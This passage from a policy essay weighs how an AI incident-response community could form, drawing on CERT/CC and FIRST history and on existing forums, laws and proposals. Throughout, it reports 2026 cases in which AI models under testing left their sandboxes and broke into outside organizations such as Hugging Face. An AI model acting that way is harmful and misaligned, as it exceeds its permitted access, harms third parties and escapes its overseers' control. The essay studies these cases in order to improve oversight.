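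Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* raises another objection, that such disclosures may be partly marketing because they advertise how capable the models are. It also notes that neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's models would have attacked anyone without a prompt. This is correct, since the testers had told the models to break into something, though not into the companies they hacked. The marketing explanation does not fit all the evidence. Hugging Face had announced the break-in before OpenAI came forward, and Anthropic's September assessment made its models look worse than its first report had.

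### One shock or many disclosures

A series of small disclosures may be able to have the effect that the worm had in a day. OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to begin its own review two days later, and Anthropic then urged other developers to do the same. *AI doesn’t need a mind to run amok* (Azhar, 2026) reports that OpenAI identified six further incidents. Developers also began to use one another's cases. Anthropic, for example, tested its own models on simplified versions of the Hugging Face and AISI incidents. METR investigated OpenAI's case with Redwood Research, agreed to investigate Anthropic's, and discussed a review with AISI. METR could therefore compare evidence from several sources, which no victim could do.

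The history of FIRST also partly supports this view. Plans for a network of response teams existed before the WANK worm, and regular workshops seem to have mattered at least as much as that emergency. Some people involved in AI security already want to cooperate. In interviews and a workshop for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 specialists ranked sharing information and incident reports second in importance among possible measures. Some of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security services to AI developers and built the tests in Anthropic's four cases, but outside reviewers checked the paper for bias. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, hoped that the Hugging Face incident would unite the industry because its interests were "very aligned", according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026).

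However, separate disclosures let each company solve its own problem. Anthropic could close its test networks without help from OpenAI, just as IBM could clean up its private network after the Christmas Tree program without founding a new organization. The companies also decide when to publish and how much to say, and a developer that finds an embarrassing case next year may disclose less or nothing at all. Nobody could have kept the Morris worm quiet in November 1988, because thousands of users already knew that their machines had stopped.

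The first response in Congress was also limited. Two representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and cited the Hugging Face incident as an example, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the draft was dated 13 July, before either company had disclosed anything. The bill's timing is less of a problem than its content, since Stoll's proposal for a clearinghouse also came before the emergency that led to one. The bill would require developers to report only a short list of serious events, and only if they happened outside structured testing. It would not have required a report on any of the test cases described here.

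A larger accident could change this. In *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (2026), Nextgov/FCW reported that former officials and security experts saw little reason to think a federal agency would escape a similar intrusion, given the government's aging networks and dependence on contractors. An agency that found a developer's AI agent in its systems would have a grievance and the money to act on it.

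So far, the disclosures have led developers to examine themselves more than they have brought victims together. The worm's victims knew they shared a problem, and some of them met in person within a week. Anthropic did not name the organizations its models had entered, for much the same reason that CERT/CC kept its callers' names secret. But CERT/CC received reports from many sites and could tell when they had the same intruder. The companies that Claude broke into had no comparable office to call and could not easily find one another.

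## Who would found an AI incident community

Eleven response teams founded the CERT-System in 1990. A similar number of organizations could found an association for AI incidents, but most would be companies, and several of those sell competing products.

### Counting the founders

The frontier developers are the obvious candidates. Six of them (Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) already exchange safety information through an industry association, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The British and Japanese AI safety institutes, the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), METR and Hugging Face would bring the total to eleven. Other choices would be just as reasonable, but a short list can include most of the organizations that have investigated or caused the best-known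 cases.

This list leaves out most makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many of these makers are Chinese, and none of the forum's six members is a Chinese company. The founders could start without them, as the CERT-System started without computer manufacturers, which had begun to join by March 1993. Political rivalry need not keep Chinese makers out forever, since Chinese, Japanese and South Korean response teams held a joint exercise in 2004.

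Their absence would still leave a large gap. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) point out that the prototype worm of June 2026 ran on publicly available models. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can search its records after an incident, as Anthropic did, but the maker of an open-weight model has no records of what a copy does on someone else's computer. Matias and Zhang therefore want incident reporting that is independent of the developers. They add that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools by early 2026.

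Many more organizations want to take part. The Open Secure AI Alliance had over 120 members by August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Telecompaper's *OpenAI signs up 130+ partners for call for action on AI security* reports that OpenAI also joined more than 130 companies in calling for a coordinated response to security threats from AI. A group of that size can sign a statement but would have trouble agreeing on rules for confidential reports. The first workshop for response teams also drew a much wider group than signed the charter the following year.

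### Competitors who report on themselves

Unlike the founding teams of 1990, AI developers compete for customers, and in the 2026 cases they would have been reporting their own mistakes. The Frontier Model Forum warns that sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear penalties, lawsuits or giving rivals an advantage. Those fears are realistic, since California's attorney general announced an investigation of OpenAI after the Hugging Face intrusion, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

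Competition has not prevented all sharing, however. The Frontier Model Forum began in July 2023 with a mandate to set up a way of exchanging safety information. Its members' experts and lawyers spent about a year working out what the exchange should cover, according to the forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, and all the members signed the agreement in March 2025. That was 20 months after the forum began, while the response teams took about 15 months to get from their first workshop to the CERT-System. The developers signed more than a year before the incidents of 2026, so they did not need a shock on the scale of the Morris worm to agree.

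What they agreed to share is narrow. The information has to concern one of three subjects:

- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards
- attempts to break into models or tamper with them
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or an ability to act without human control

Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as testing models or improving safeguards. FIRST's 1992 rules controlled who could see a report but contained little about how recipients could use it. Developers needed the extra limit because a rival could use a report to improve its own products.

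A developer whose model had broken into another company could describe the case as evidence of a dangerous capability. But the most useful lesson from OpenAI's case was how its staff missed the early signs, and that lesson does not fit easily under any of the three headings. A new association would have to persuade developers to share their own failures as well as their models' weaknesses.

### Shared training and closed models

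The researchers who stopped the Morris worm had the same UNIX source code, so programmers at one university could read and test a patch from another. Frontier developers keep most of their models closed, so an engineer at Anthropic cannot inspect an OpenAI model to find out why it left its test environment. Even OpenAI's engineers may not be able to tell from the model alone.

The people involved have more in common than the models do. They often have similar research training, and they move between companies, universities and governments. *Trust but Verify*, a report on California's AI law by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), is one example. By the time it appeared, one of its writers had moved to the state office that receives incident reports, another had gone to Anthropic, and one of its advisers had joined OpenAI. Similar moves helped FIRST's members trust commercial teams in the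 1990s. Such moves can also raise doubts about independence when people join companies they have written about.

There is no agreed definition of an AI incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) considers harm that AI systems cause but leaves out attacks in which an outsider compromises an AI system. The SEI's AI team began with weaknesses in the AI systems that defense and national security organizations use. Complete lists of incidents based on these two scopes could have few entries in common.

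The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, has a broader definition. In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) quotes its 2024 wording for a serious AI hazard, which covers any event that "could plausibly lead to" serious harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment. He approves of including near misses but thinks the wording gives staff no clear way to decide whether an event qualifies. In his example, someone is about to use an AI system to strengthen an attack on a water treatment plant. The developer's staff on duty may know nothing about water plants, and so cannot judge what the attack could plausibly lead to.

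Gekker and colleagues list common terminology as a priority for AI security. The response teams managed with loose definitions, and CERT/CC's staff resisted formal rules for years. Loose definitions worked because the caller usually decided that there was a problem. But when a developer has to decide whether to report itself, a vague definition makes it easy to conclude that nothing reportable happened.

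### Whether one developer's remedy helps another

AI developers cannot install one another's fixes the way sites installed Berkeley's patches, and a fix is hard to check even on the model it was made for. Microsoft explains that responders to an ordinary security incident can reproduce the fault, repair the code and show that the fault is gone. A model may respond differently to the same prompt the next day, so one good answer is little evidence that a fix worked. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) advises organizations that patches and fixed procedures are not enough for systems whose behavior changes during operation.

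Developers can still help one another find problems. The Frontier Model Forum reports in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* that its members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks. Each developer can try these on its own models, but then has to work out its own correction. Developers can also turn an incident into a test for other models, as Anthropic did with the Hugging Face and British cases. Response teams had a similar test in 1989, when Oberman's program searched VAX computers for the weaknesses that WANK used. Unlike a developer whose model fails a test, a manager whose computer failed Oberman's check knew exactly what to change.

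Precautions around a model are easier to copy, because any developer can disconnect its test machines from the internet or check a contractor's configuration, whatever model it is testing.

A repair can also help many organizations if they all use the same model. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* warns that a flaw in one model may recur in dozens of products and services. The developer can repair the model for all of those products at once if they call it on the developer's servers, but if they contain copies of an open-weight model, each owner has to replace its own copy, much as each site in 1988 had to install Berkeley's patches. Open-weight models are therefore the closest modern equivalent of Berkeley UNIX, but their makers are the least represented in existing groups.

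An AI incident community would have warnings, tests and precautions to exchange from the start. It would have fewer complete fixes to share than the founders of the CERT-System did, and members might wait longer to see a benefit.

### What exists in late 2026

The SEI, which runs CERT/CC, started an AI Security Incident Response Team in August 2023. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*, the team was fully operational by October. It combines network engineers and system administrators with AI specialists. After six months, its leaders estimated that at least a fifth of the team's structure would have to change.

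A newer platform, FLARE-AI, lets anyone fill in a form about an AI flaw or incident and send it to recipients they choose, including developers, government agencies, incident databases and the SEI. At the SEI, staff from CERT/CC and the AI team review the report and contact every affected company if necessary. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads the AI team's work, says people usually report a flaw to one vendor and cannot check whether others have it too. Carnegie Mellon University gives no figures for how often people have used the platform.

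The AI Incident Database collects accounts of harm from AI systems, and volunteers and editors classify them. Thousands of researchers and engineers have used its work, but its organizers call their achievements "far from enough". It is mainly a public record for people to learn from later, and it does not send anyone to help a victim.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum have shared information under their agreement, and the Forum credits the agreement with specific improvements in safety and security. The Forum has described the kinds of information shared but has not said how many reports members made or whether any concerned an incident like those of 2026.

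The US government has concentrated on attacks against essential services. In July 2026 the White House said it would bring together AI developers and providers of these services to share information on cybersecurity vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). The report appeared the day before Hugging Face announced its break-in. In November a federal AI task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks that use AI. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), citing Reuters, adds that a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information was close to expiring.

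It is also uncertain which agency would run a federal center. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, is not on the task force. In *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026), experts say CISA's absence could make it harder to work with operators of critical infrastructure. By contrast, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes an August report that had recommended designating AI as critical infrastructure and putting CISA in charge.

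California's SB 53, signed in 2025, already requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. An official from that office told legislators in August that the Hugging Face intrusion had not met the threshold. Mission Local reports that the law covers a limited set of events outside evaluations, such as injuries and dangerously deceptive behavior by a model. Amendments had also restricted some categories to incidents that caused actual harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

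Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. The office's first annual report on incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The law exempts the incident reports themselves from public records requests, CalMatters notes, so other developers may not learn much from them. New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws that deal with incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes.

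The European Union has its own reporting rules under the AI Act, and OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face case. But GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* finds that these rules do not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn.

In November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which includes a promise to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the call sets no deadlines. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not.

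| Body or rule | Who reports what to whom | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| SEI's AI team and FLARE-AI | Anyone can report AI flaws and incidents to the SEI, developers or others | Team at work since 2023; no figures for FLARE-AI |
| AI Incident Database | Contributors send accounts of harm to editors, who publish them | Researchers and engineers use it widely |
| Frontier Model Forum | Six developers tell one another about flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | In use, but without published figures |
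| US coordination group | AI developers and essential services are to share vulnerabilities | Announced in July 2026 |
| SB 53 | Frontier developers report critical safety incidents to a California office | Did not cover the Hugging Face case; first annual report due in January 2027 |
| EU rules | Developers report incidents to EU authorities | OpenAI gave notice of the Hugging Face case |
| Paris Call | Signers promise shared alerts about serious incidents | Signed in November 2026 |

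Many parts of a community therefore exist, but no body brings developers, victims, government testers and response teams together to compare cases. GovAI points out that the public learned of the 2026 incidents from outside research and from announcements by developers, victims and government testers, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws.

### Extending the existing response teams

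Existing response teams could fill this gap. Victims of a break-in need help before they know whether an AI agent was responsible, and FIRST's more than 800 member teams already take such calls. These teams have staff, working relationships and rules for confidential information. McIlvenny and her colleague Gregory Touhill concluded from their first months with the SEI's AI team that "AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities", and that established security procedures could evolve to handle them.

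The Hugging Face case shows how useful an intermediary could be, because the victim and the developer each held part of the evidence. A response team with a contact at every frontier developer could have described the attack to all of them in confidence and asked them to search their records. CERT/CC did much the same in its early years when it warned managers about intruders they had not noticed. An existing institution could do this if it had a list of contacts and the developers agreed to answer.

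After a developer answers, CERT/CC would still need the developer's records and expertise to find out why a model attacked. Developers would have to give these voluntarily, since CERT/CC has no more authority over OpenAI than it had over Sun. The SEI also has an interest in a larger role for its own team. Still, CERT/CC began with few specialists of its own, so a lack of AI expertise at the start would not rule it out.

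### A voluntary forum of AI teams

The alternative closest to the CERT-System is a voluntary association of the teams that deal with AI incidents at developers, government institutes and independent evaluators. These teams have the records and expertise that response teams lack, and they could start without a new law. The Frontier Model Forum already has working arrangements for protecting trade secrets and complying with competition law, which are among the hardest things to prepare.

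Such an association would be most valuable for near misses. The forum argues that a legal duty to report every anomaly would make the important cases harder to spot, and that people share early warnings more freely when they can't be penalized for it. If OpenAI had told the other developers in late May 2026 that its agents were reaching the internet, Anthropic might have searched its records two months sooner, and its victims could have been warned earlier.

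The same episode is also evidence against relying on the forum as it stands. Both companies belonged to it and had signed its agreement, yet Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI's public announcement in July. A company can't share a warning through the forum until the right people inside the company know about it. OpenAI's managers had missed the early signs, so they may have had nothing they thought worth sharing.

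A broader association would also need a convener that everyone trusts. The forum represents developers, so a company that one of their models had attacked might hesitate to confide in it. The forum plans to try sharing with other frontier developers and is exploring how to include governments, but it does not yet include victims. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a separate standards body without government oversight and hope to open it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. These competitors are willing to found an institution together, but it is unclear whether they would admit outsiders who might criticize them.

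The SEI or METR might be able to play the part that CERT/CC and NIST played in 1989, since neither has power over the developers or competes with them. Funding would be a harder problem, because a convener that depended on the developers for it would be less credible to everyone else.

### Reports to a government agency

Ortega, who works at the AI evaluation company Apollo Research, proposes compulsory reporting. He models it on nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research, where operators have to report warning signs as well as disasters. In 2024, for instance, an American nuclear utility had to report that a backup containment structure had stopped working for eight hours, although the reactor was never in danger.

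Under his proposal, a developer would first write a "national security case", a structured argument with evidence that a model is safe enough to release. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in that argument. Suppose a developer has claimed that its model cannot meaningfully help an amateur attack critical infrastructure, and then finds that the model is coaching someone to attack an electrical substation. The event counts as an incident because it contradicts the claim, so staff do not have to estimate the likely damage.

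The developer would then have 24 hours to notify a government agency, which could coordinate an emergency response. Afterwards, the agency could examine the developer's documents and model to find the cause, and order every relevant developer to improve its precautions. These powers address two objections to voluntary cooperation: that a developer could withhold its records, and that competitors could ignore the lessons of its accident.

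The proposal has gaps that Ortega mostly acknowledges. Developers would have a reason to claim as little as possible, so he suggests that the agency review each safety case before release. He leaves open whether the rules should apply to open-weight models. The scheme covers models only after public release, so it would probably have missed the 2026 cases, which happened during testing. GovAI would close this last gap by extending reporting to near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.

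Political support for compulsory reporting has grown since the summer. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) uses the Hugging Face case to argue for stronger requirements. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). On 18 November the state published recommendations for wider incident reporting and a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These are still recommendations, and a state agency would have limited reach over developers outside California.

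A reporting duty would not by itself create a community. Companies send their reports to an agency and may hear nothing about what others reported. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that developers will share less with one another if sharing can trigger a duty to report. The Forum's members would have to report, so they have an interest in narrow rules, but CIAC and CERT/CC also depended on callers who did not fear a penalty.

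Governments could reduce this conflict. GovAI suggests trying out "safe harbor" arrangements, which would give some legal protection to developers that report early and candidly. Governments could also follow American aviation, where one agency investigates accidents and another makes the safety rules. Ortega uses both agencies as models but would give their powers to a single agency. If governments kept the powers separate, investigators could meet regularly with developers, victims and response teams to discuss what had gone wrong, and would have no power to punish anyone for what they heard.
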